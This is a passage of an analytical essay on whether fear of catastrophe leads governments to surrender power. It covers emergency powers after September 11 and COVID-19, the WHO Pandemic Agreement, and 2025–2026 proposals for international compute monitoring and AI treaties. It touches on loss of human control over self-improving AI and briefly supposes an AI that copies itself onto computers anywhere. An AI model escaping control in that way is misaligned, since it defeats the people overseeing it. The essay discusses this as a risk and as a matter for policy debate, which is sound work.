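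In *Emergencies: On the Misuse of Government Powers* (2022), Bjørnskov and Voigt found that natural disasters of a given severity killed more people in countries whose constitutions gave the executive more emergency powers. Their preferred explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext for strengthening themselves. But countries that suffer badly from disasters might write stronger emergency powers into their constitutions, so the finding is far from conclusive. Still, it casts some doubt on the assumption that giving up freedom at least makes people safer.

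The V-Dem Institute, a research group in Sweden that rates democracies, tracked how governments behaved during the pandemic. It found major violations of international norms in nine democracies, moderate violations in 23, and major or moderate violations in 55 autocracies. The violations included censoring the media and setting no time limit on emergency measures. V-Dem concluded that the pandemic had only limited direct effects on the global level of democracy. It also found that countries with more violations did not have lower death rates.

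### Do officials panic first?

In a 2021 essay for the BBC, Luke Kemp, who studies existential risk at the University of Cambridge, argued that ordinary people seldom panic in disasters and mostly help one another. In Kemp's view, those in charge are the ones who overreact, seeking more control than the danger requires, partly because they expect the public to become a mob. Kemp calls this overreaction the "Stomp Reflex".

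Hurricane Katrina is the standard example of what sociologists call elite panic. In 2005, while people were still stranded in flooded houses, the mayor of New Orleans ordered police to stop rescuing them and go after looters. Many of the worst reports of violence turned out to be false.

The phone records programme fits Kemp's argument well, because officials built it in secret rather than in response to frightened voters. Lockdowns fit less well, since many people in Britain had already started staying at home before the first one was announced in March 2020, and 93% of people in a YouGov poll supported it. Kemp still seems to be right that public fear isn't necessary for overreach. That partly strengthens the argument that a global authority is likely, since a few frightened leaders might agree to one without much public demand. It also weakens the argument, because leaders who want more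 control usually want it for themselves.

### Pandemic powers mostly ended

In 2020 governments closed schools, borders and churches and told billions of people to stay at home. Very few of those restrictions remain. Britain's Parliament let most of the temporary powers in its Coronavirus Act expire by March 2022, and China abandoned its lockdowns that December, after protests. The American national emergency ended in April 2023.

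Governments did extend some powers beyond their original purpose. From March 2020 to May 2023, the United States used a public health rule known as Title 42 to expel people at its borders almost three million times, continuing long after most other restrictions had ended. Israel's security service, Shin Bet, had secretly tracked phones since 2002 to catch terrorists. In March 2020 the government began using the same system to find people who had been near a carrier of the virus. The Supreme Court later restricted this use, but the government briefly revived it when the Omicron variant appeared in late 2021.

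By late 2021, more than half of US states had passed laws that limited the powers of public health officials, in some cases leaving them with less authority than before the pandemic. Higgs's ratchet account, in which governments keep some of the power they gain in a crisis, does not easily explain these laws.

Many of the pandemic powers ended, while the anti-terrorism powers lasted much longer. One likely reason is that everybody could feel a lockdown, while hardly anyone noticed the NSA's surveillance. A pandemic also has something like an end, because people gain immunity and hospitals empty, whereas no government could announce that terrorism was over.

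### What the World Health Organization could order

When COVID-19 spread in 2020, a global body for such crises already existed, the UN's World Health Organization (WHO). It works under the International Health Regulations, which legally bind 196 parties and require governments to report a possible international health emergency within 24 hours of assessing it. The WHO's Director-General can declare such an emergency, and did so for COVID-19 on 30 January 2020.

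The declaration lets the Director-General recommend measures, but countries don't have to follow them. The WHO could not order a lockdown, close a border, make anyone take a vaccine or send investigators into a country without its permission. The international team studying the origins of the virus did not reach Wuhan, where the outbreak began, until January 2021, and some of its members complained that China had not given them the raw data on early patients.

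Governments ignored the WHO's advice when it suited them. The WHO advised against travel restrictions in early 2020, and dozens of countries imposed them anyway. When vaccines arrived, rich countries bought most of the early supply, although the WHO was asking them to share. National governments had gained enormous powers because of fear, while the WHO remained an adviser.

### The Pandemic Agreement

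The next attempt to transfer power came in negotiations over a new treaty, which began in December 2021. Opponents soon called the treaty a step towards world government. The former congresswoman Michele Bachmann warned in 2022 that changes to the health regulations would create a platform for global governance, and in March 2023 Elon Musk wrote that "Countries should not cede authority to WHO". The British politician Nigel Farage helped found a campaign against the WHO's growing power.

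Some governments proposed removing the word "non-binding" from the definition of WHO recommendations in the International Health Regulations, and having countries promise to follow the recommendations in an emergency. These proposals gave critics some grounds for concern, but other governments rejected them, and the amendments that countries adopted in June 2024 left the recommendations non-binding.

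The World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement, which the WHO calls legally binding, on 20 May 2025. In response to critics, the agreement states that nothing in it gives the WHO authority to direct or change any country's laws or policies, or to make countries "ban or accept travellers, impose vaccination mandates" or lock down. A country can withdraw with a year's notice once the agreement has been in force there for two years. Critics could reply that later amendments might go further, but each country would have to accept them for itself.

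The difficult part is an annex on Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing. A country that finds a dangerous new virus would quickly share samples and genetic data, and in return countries would get fairer access to the vaccines and drugs companies make from them. Poorer countries have long wanted such a deal. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing samples of bird flu because it expected the resulting vaccines to go to richer countries. Under the agreement, participating manufacturers would make about a fifth of their pandemic production available to the WHO, at least half of that as a donation.

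The WHO says that countries cannot sign or ratify the agreement until they finish the annex. They missed the first deadline, in May 2026. Health Policy Watch's *Member States Support Extending Talks on Pandemic Agreement Annex, Propose New ‘Method’* describes a stark split between rich and poor countries, with Pakistan objecting to any deal that protects "the commercial privileges of a handful of manufacturers". Another round of talks in September ended without consensus, partly because countries disagreed about which laboratories and databases should take part and what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential". However, Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reports that delegates said positions were getting closer.

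After two more weeks of talks in November, co-chair Tovar da Silva Nunes, a Brazilian ambassador, reported considerable progress on both access and benefits (News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*, 2026). The countries now aim to submit the annex to the assembly in May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). The agreement then needs 60 ratifications, so it can hardly take effect before the eighth year after the outbreak in Wuhan.

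The United States will not be among the 60. President Trump ordered the country out of the WHO on his first day back in office, in January 2025, and American negotiators left the talks. In July 2025 the administration also rejected the amended health regulations, arguing that they threatened American sovereignty. The withdrawal took effect a year after Trump's order, with American dues unpaid.

Opponents of the treaty might say, and be partly right, that it is harmless only because they fought it. But any campaign for a global health authority would have to overcome the same opposition, and this one began when conditions should have been most favorable, after millions of recent deaths from a virus that had spread worldwide.

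### From a pandemic to extinction

The WHO estimates that the pandemic caused about 15 million extra deaths in 2020 and 2021, or roughly one person in 500. Bostrom's threshold for the devastation of civilisation is almost eighty times that death toll, and is still well short of extinction. Few people in 2001 or 2020 thought that humanity might end.

The people Alsan and colleagues surveyed were worried about a disease that most patients survive. They would probably give up more of their civil liberties to avoid certain death, but nobody can estimate how much more from responses to much smaller fears. In both crises, people also accepted new powers after watching others die, whereas an existential catastrophe would leave nobody to react to it. Fear of such a catastrophe would have to come from a smaller disaster that people took as a warning, or from forecasts, which are easier to dismiss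 than deaths people have seen.

Governments did not transfer their powers to a global authority in these emergencies, but that is also less reassuring than it looks. A rich country could protect most of its own people from COVID-19 by closing its borders and buying vaccines first, so it had little need for a global authority. These measures would not work against an engineered pathogen that no vaccine stops, or against an AI that can copy itself onto computers anywhere. Governments facing those dangers would have a stronger reason to pool their powers than they had in 2020, though they might still disagree about who should hold them.

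September 11 may be a better guide than COVID-19 to how long a global authority's emergency powers would last. Fear of AI or engineered diseases would have no obvious end, because people would still know how to build them, and inspections of laboratories or data centres would inconvenience very few voters. In both respects, the powers would resemble the NSA's collection of phone records more than a lockdown.

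## Proposals to control AI internationally, and what governments have done

In May 2023 several hundred scientists and executives signed a one-sentence warning that AI could drive humanity extinct, and that lowering this risk should be "a global priority" alongside preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which were building the most capable systems. That September Oliver Dowden, Britain's deputy prime minister, repeated the sentence to the UN General Assembly (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, 2025).

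The sentence proposed no remedy. An open letter two months earlier had asked AI laboratories to pause their largest projects for six months, and none did. In October 2025 a new statement called for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at essentially every mental task. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence was safe and the public strongly supported it. Tens of thousands of people signed the statement, but it did not specify who would enforce the ban.

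### What the polls measure

In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a late September poll of 2,140 adults, 64% of Americans said AI was moving too fast and only 8% said too slowly. The share who said too fast was 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans. About eight in ten said that keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government, and slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China.

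People can want AI to slow down without fearing extinction. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), a truck driver in Minnesota said his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks. Most people also don't want AI to stop, according to *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026). But over half of the voters in a study described in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) opposed letting companies build superintelligence.

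There is less evidence about treaties. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 400 American voters and about 120 AI researchers on who should manage the risks of advanced AI. More than half of each group chose an option that combined international treaties, intergovernmental organisations and charities. The researchers may not be typical, because only 1.5% of the 8,000 invited took part.

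Respondents to that survey were not asked whether foreign inspectors should be allowed into American data centres. In 1945 and 1946, Americans supported a stronger world organisation, but their support fell when pollsters asked about handing over the secret of the atomic bomb. Opinion on AI could shift in the same way.

### Three designs

Most proposals for international control rely on compute, the computing power used to train and run AI. Developers create a model in a training run, which can use thousands of specialised chips for months. The usual measure of a run's size is the number of arithmetic operations it requires, or FLOP. A government can't easily predict how capable a model will be, but it can count chips and estimate how many operations they have performed.

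The most familiar design is an agency modelled on the IAEA's nuclear inspectorate. UN Secretary-General António Guterres expressed support for one in 2023 (*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, 2023), and so did the leaders of OpenAI. Companies would keep their data centres, and inspectors would check how the centres were used.

A joint laboratory would go further, because governments would do the most dangerous work together and forbid anyone else to do it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) compares several versions. Bilge's proposal would reserve all training above 10²³ FLOP for a Joint AI Safety Laboratory, and ban training above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP even there. Miotti and Wasil would give a Multinational AGI Consortium a monopoly on training above 10²⁴ FLOP.

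This proposal is close to the American plan of 1946, under which an international authority would have run the dangerous nuclear plants itself. Both have the advantage that inspectors who also do research are less likely to fall behind. But gathering the most capable AI in one place would make it easier for someone to seize power.

The third design, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would stop the development of superintelligence altogether. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI, and Peter Thiel once helped to fund it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) sets out the design as a full draft treaty.

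| Design | Who decides | What it monitors | How it enforces the rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inspection agency | A board of member governments | Large data centres and training runs | Reports violations to governments, which may impose sanctions |
| Joint laboratory | The governments that own it | Everyone else's large training runs | Bans training above a threshold outside the laboratory |
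| MIRI draft treaty | The United States and China, by consensus | Chips, training runs and some research | Export controls and sanctions, then disruption of the project |

### A treaty run by two governments

The MIRI draft would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would need neither, and existing models could stay in use. The upper limit is below the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system.

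To enforce the limits, governments would find the world's AI chips and track new ones as they left the factory. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s outside a monitored site. The H100 is a widely used AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals.

An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would govern the treaty. Both countries would have to agree to any new policy, and either could veto the technical staff's decisions. In an emergency, the Director-General could tighten a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. The emergency powers that governments took after September 11 rarely had such a short time limit.

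The council would also have to approve surprise inspections. Under the draft's voting rules, China and the United States could apparently each block inspections of sites on their own territory. Scher and colleagues try to make up for this with permanent inspectors at data centres, interviews with researchers and each country's own spies. These might well detect cheating by a great power, but the other great power would have only the remedies it has today: sanctions, war or leaving the treaty.

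Smaller countries would have far less protection. The draft denies AI chips to any country that stays out, and treats any large unauthorised project as an attempt to build superintelligence. If sanctions failed, members could "disrupt, slow, or impede" the project by other means. Yudkowsky had been blunter in *Time* in 2023, writing that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

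For most of the world, this would be a global authority, with rules that are backed by force and bind even countries that never signed. It would not be the single world state Thiel describes, because the two governments on the council would remain rivals and either could wreck the arrangement. It looks more like the "unjust peace" of his Rome lectures, because people in countries such as Brazil and India would live under limits set in Washington and Beijing and could not vote against them.

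The ban could also last a long time. The draft sets conditions for lifting it rather than a date, such as a multi-year record of solving problems in AI alignment, the work of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend. Scher and colleagues expect this might take decades. Both governments would have to agree to lift the ban, so either could prolong it.

The treaty's proponents admit that it creates tools a repressive government could misuse, but argue that the present course is worse because between one and ten people might end up controlling the first superintelligence. This argument is strong if superintelligence is close and someone can control it. If superintelligence is far off, the treaty would create these tools well before they were needed.

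### Would it have to monitor every keystroke?

Under all three designs, the authority would start by monitoring data centres, and people could write whatever they liked on ordinary computers. This is less intrusive than the world state Thiel expects, which would monitor every keystroke.

Supporters think this is enough because training a leading model takes thousands of expensive chips. Few companies can make them, and a large cluster uses so much electricity that it is hard to hide. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the research they want to restrict.

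A fixed limit on training compute becomes less effective over time, because developers need less compute each year to train a model of the same ability. Scher and colleagues use an estimate from a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues that the number of operations needed falls by about two-thirds a year. Nuclear inspectors don't face this problem, because the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb doesn't fall at that rate.

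If a model takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train when the treaty begins, sixteen H100s running at half their rated speed would need four years to train it. That is the largest cluster outside the monitoring system, so unmonitored clusters are fairly harmless at first. The next table shows what happens if training keeps getting three times as efficient each year. The last column gives the cluster size at which monitoring would have to start to keep the limit as strict as in the first year.

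| Years after the treaty begins | FLOP to train an equally capable model | Time on 16 H100s | Monitoring has to start at |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 4 years | 16 H100s |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 16 months | About 5 H100s |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 5 months | About 2 H100s |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 8 weeks | Less than one H100 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 18 days | One top gaming card |

After four years, the authority would have to monitor computers in people's homes or accept a weaker limit. The estimate is uncertain. Ho and colleagues give a range from slightly under twofold to slightly over fivefold a year, which would put the last row about three to seven and a half years away. Their data also predate the use of AI to do much of the research.

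DeepSeek-R1 took more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train and did not threaten civilisation, so the example doesn't show that a gaming computer could end the world in four years. If dangerous models take 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times as much, it would be about another four years before a gaming card could train them. A treaty that delayed them by only eight years might still be worth having if researchers used the time well.

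Scher and colleagues recognize this problem. To prevent the situations in the table's lower rows, their draft restricts research that would make training more efficient. They write that monitoring consumer computers may be impossible and that trying would be "certainly not morally desirable." But a research ban has its own drawbacks. It would restrict ideas, which people can write on a whiteboard, and inspectors would interview scientists about their work and check that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods.

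So Thiel is wrong about what these proposals would monitor now, but he has a point about where monitoring could lead. An authority that kept the same goal while training became cheaper would have to monitor smaller and smaller machines. A useful test of any compute treaty is whether its founders said in advance what they would do when monitoring data centres was no longer enough. The MIRI draft addresses this by restricting research. Without such a plan, officials would have a reason to ask for more surveillance every year.

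Limits on new training also cannot stop people from causing harm with a dangerous model that has already been trained, since running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. Scher and colleagues say that controlling this would require more invasive measures. In November 2025, they believed their plan would work if countries adopted it then, but that claim is weaker a year later because models are much more capable.

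### The case for resilience

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject all three designs. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change the world about as much as electricity did, and roughly as slowly. A laboratory can improve a model in months, but hospitals, banks and armies take years or decades to reorganise around it, and people notice and fix failures during that time.

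Narayanan and Kapoor therefore prefer resilience to non-proliferation. A non-proliferation policy tries to keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands by limiting who can build it. They think this is very hard to enforce and would concentrate AI in a few companies or governments, so that one error or break-in could affect everybody. Resilience means making society harder to damage. If AI helps criminals write convincing scam emails, for example, email filters and banks can stop the scams whichever model wrote them. Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to collect reports of AI accidents, protect whistleblowers and pay for research on risks. These measures would be useful whether or not the two men are right about the speed of change.

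Scher and colleagues reply that some attacks, possibly including those with biological weapons, are much cheaper than any defence against them. Even where defences eventually succeed, attackers may have a head start. For instance, AI might become able to break into power stations before anyone has used it to secure them.

The deeper disagreement is about where AI has to spread before it becomes dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor have good historical evidence that whole economies adopt new technology slowly. But AI that improves AI only has to spread within the company that made it, where staff are eager to use it and don't have to persuade outside institutions, such as hospitals, to adopt it. If that kind of progress continues, society might have far less time to adapt than it had with electricity.

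Kapoor can still point to limits in what AI can do. In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, asked leading models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that Kapoor was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks. AI that can't yet choose good research questions still needs people, who work more slowly.

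### Does fear help the leading companies?

In October 2025 David Sacks, an AI adviser to President Trump, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it so that they benefit it instead. For example, if every model needed a $10 million safety audit, a trillion-dollar company could easily pay, but a start-up with $20 million would have to spend half its money on one audit and might not survive.

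Some evidence supports the charge. In 2023 OpenAI publicly called for governments to license the most powerful models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. The same year, *Time* reported that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to weaken its AI law. A company that asks for licences in general but opposes particular rules may well want respectability or protection from competitors.

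But much of the industry's money has gone into fighting regulation. Leading the Future, a political fund, started with more than $100 million from the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Ron Conway and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. According to Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, it aimed to discourage politicians from regulating AI. People who expected fear to bring them a profitable monopoly would hardly have paid for that. (Anthropic, on the other side, gave $20 million to a group that supports regulation, so Sacks could answer that companies simply disagree about what is good for them.)

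The charge that warnings of existential risk serve to protect large AI companies is strongest against licensing, which leaves the largest companies in business and burdens newcomers. It is weak against a compute cap like the one in the MIRI draft treaty. The draft has no rules for training below 10²² FLOP, so small start-ups could carry on. It would forbid OpenAI and Anthropic from training their next models, which someone trying to protect those companies would not propose. Many of the scientists who signed the 2023 warning also have no AI company to protect.

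### The UN can study AI but not control it

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a 40-expert scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel summarises research on risks and opportunities, and governments discuss that research at the dialogue. Neither body can inspect data centres or issue binding orders, and neither covers military AI. When the assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against.

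The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 members, adopted the first binding treaty on AI in 2024. Druzin and colleagues complain that it does not address the risk of extinction. They argue that governments already have a legal duty to do so, because international law requires them to take precautions against irreversible harm even when the science is uncertain. Even if this duty exists, no court could force a great power to fulfil it.

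By September 2026 Guterres was asking countries to share information about safety risks and set up a joint framework for managing them. That was much less than the agency he had supported three years earlier.

### America tightens control at home

In September 2025, Michael Kratsios of the White House told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance" over AI. A day earlier, Trump had told the General Assembly that his government would lead an international effort to enforce the ban on biological weapons, using an AI verification system, so the administration's objection apparently did not extend to using AI for international enforcement.

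American domestic AI policy changed in 2026. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking skill. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a "remarkable shift" among Trump's officials, who had spent months dismissing worries about national security. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that in October the White House created a Super Intelligence Force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. It has given the leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), companies in practice already need the administration's approval to release an advanced model.

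Internationally, the United States still opposes global governance of AI. In June an American official offered other countries "innovation sovereignty" instead of a global framework, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). On 22 September Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would reject any "globalist scheme" to control AI and promised to watch it through the Department of Justice, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). Two days later, Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti* reported that Kratsios had warned the Security Council against letting international dialogue drift towards global governance.

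Trump's main argument against slowing AI development is that China would gain an advantage. This fits Nathan Sears's finding that great powers compete when their leaders describe a danger as a threat to the nation. Fear of AI led the American government to take more power, but it did not share that power with an international authority.

Congress may add to it. Three bills would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models:

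- The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also let the regulator limit how fast a company's models improve.

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the bills, and point out that its power over the rate of progress could effectively ban fully automated AI research. It is also the only one with a Republican sponsor. Irwin (2026) reports in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have announced a separate bill to ban superintelligence outright.

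None of these bills is law. Democrats won both chambers in November, by at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), so a bill will have a better chance of passing from January, though Trump could veto it.

### China's offer and Europe's powers

China has publicly taken the opposite position. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with its headquarters in Shanghai. China does not oppose international oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). Gold noted in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (2026) that Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" contrasts even with Xi Jinping's position.

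It is hard to know how much of this China means. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, see its diplomacy at the UN as an attempt to gain ground on the United States. As in 1946, a government risks little by endorsing controls that its rival is certain to refuse. A better test would be whether China let foreigners inspect a Chinese data centre, but it has not had to decide because the United States has refused the controls.

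The European Union has gone furthest in giving power to a body above the nation state. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale in the EU, and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The strictest duties apply to the most capable models, which the law presumes to include any trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

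The EU's AI Act gives it real power over foreign companies, because few of them want to lose the European market. But the law covers only one region, and member states can leave the EU, as Britain did. Fear of extinction had little to do with the law's origin. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, when it was mostly about safety and fundamental rights. Druzin and colleagues object that the law still doesn't directly confront the risk of extinction. However, a code of practice from July 2025 tells developers to assess the danger of losing control of their models.

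### Burnham's Manchester Compact

Britain is making the most ambitious current attempt at a worldwide agreement. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AI might soon be able to improve itself with little or no human involvement. The government's AI Security Institute had just warned him that there were "no known methods" for making sure a model always does what its developers intend, according to a letter quoted in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026).

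Burnham wants the G20, a group of the largest economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
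- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The list includes no world body and no penalty for breaking the rules. The guardrails are close to what Narayanan and Kapoor would accept, apart from the implied worry about self-improving AI. Thiel would find little in them to call a world state, but the independent experts would need the right to enter companies, and that power could grow into something like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

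The United States may reject even this. Before the G20 summit in Miami this December, a White House official said the country would urge members not to create any new bodies to oversee AI (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*). The G20 works by consensus, so one member's refusal can leave a text without substance. Burnham has put the international deal ahead of a British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). If the deal fails, Britain will have spent a year with neither an international agreement nor its own AI law.

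### A year is a long time in AI

METR measures AI progress by how long the tasks that AI can do would take a skilled person. In March 2025 the best models succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person about an hour. METR's original chart showed this length doubling about every four months, according to Newsroom America. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) have since added much longer tasks and found, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that some abilities are still improving exponentially.

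If the length of tasks that AI models can complete keeps doubling every four months, it will grow eightfold in a year, which is roughly how long Burnham has to negotiate the Manchester Compact. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed, when the tasks would be about 23 times as long. The trend may not last, and it covers mainly software tasks whose results are easy to check. Still, a treaty based on what models can do when talks begin could be badly out of date by the time it is agreed.

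AI also seems to be speeding up its own development. METR's October 2026 study of Anthropic suggests that the company's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks that AI could be fully improving itself in less than a year. This extrapolates from one company's recent record, and a bottleneck could still appear.

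Outsiders can't check much of this because, for now, the companies decide what the public learns about the fastest-moving part of AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic let the evaluators publish their main conclusions about risk but, to avoid helping competitors, removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Nuclear inspectors also keep commercial secrets, but they report to an agency that governments control.

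### Which of the six steps have occurred?

A prime minister, many leading scientists and the heads of several AI companies say that people could lose control of AI. Polls show that most Americans want AI development to slow down, but the responses also reflect fears about jobs, so it is less clear how many voters expect a catastrophe.

There is some consent to AI controls, but only to national ones. The Trump administration began to review models before release, and all three main bills in Congress would have looked extreme two years ago. These powers are milder than the ones the argument is about. They apply to a handful of companies, and no ordinary citizen has had to give up anything.

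Governments have not transferred control of AI to a global authority. The UN bodies can only study and discuss AI, and the EU's powers are regional. The United States, which has the most advanced AI, has become more worried about the technology but still opposes any global control of it. By contrast, in 1946, when it was the leading nuclear power, it proposed a global authority over atomic energy.

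No global authority over AI exists yet, so it can't be judged whether one would be permanent or proportionate to the danger. AI has not stagnated, and is progressing faster than it was when the 2023 warning came out.

A serious accident might change American policy within weeks, and the MIRI draft would be ready. Those who expect fear to produce a global authority could therefore argue that it is still early. But the powers most likely to grow after an accident are those that the European Commission and the American and Chinese governments already have.
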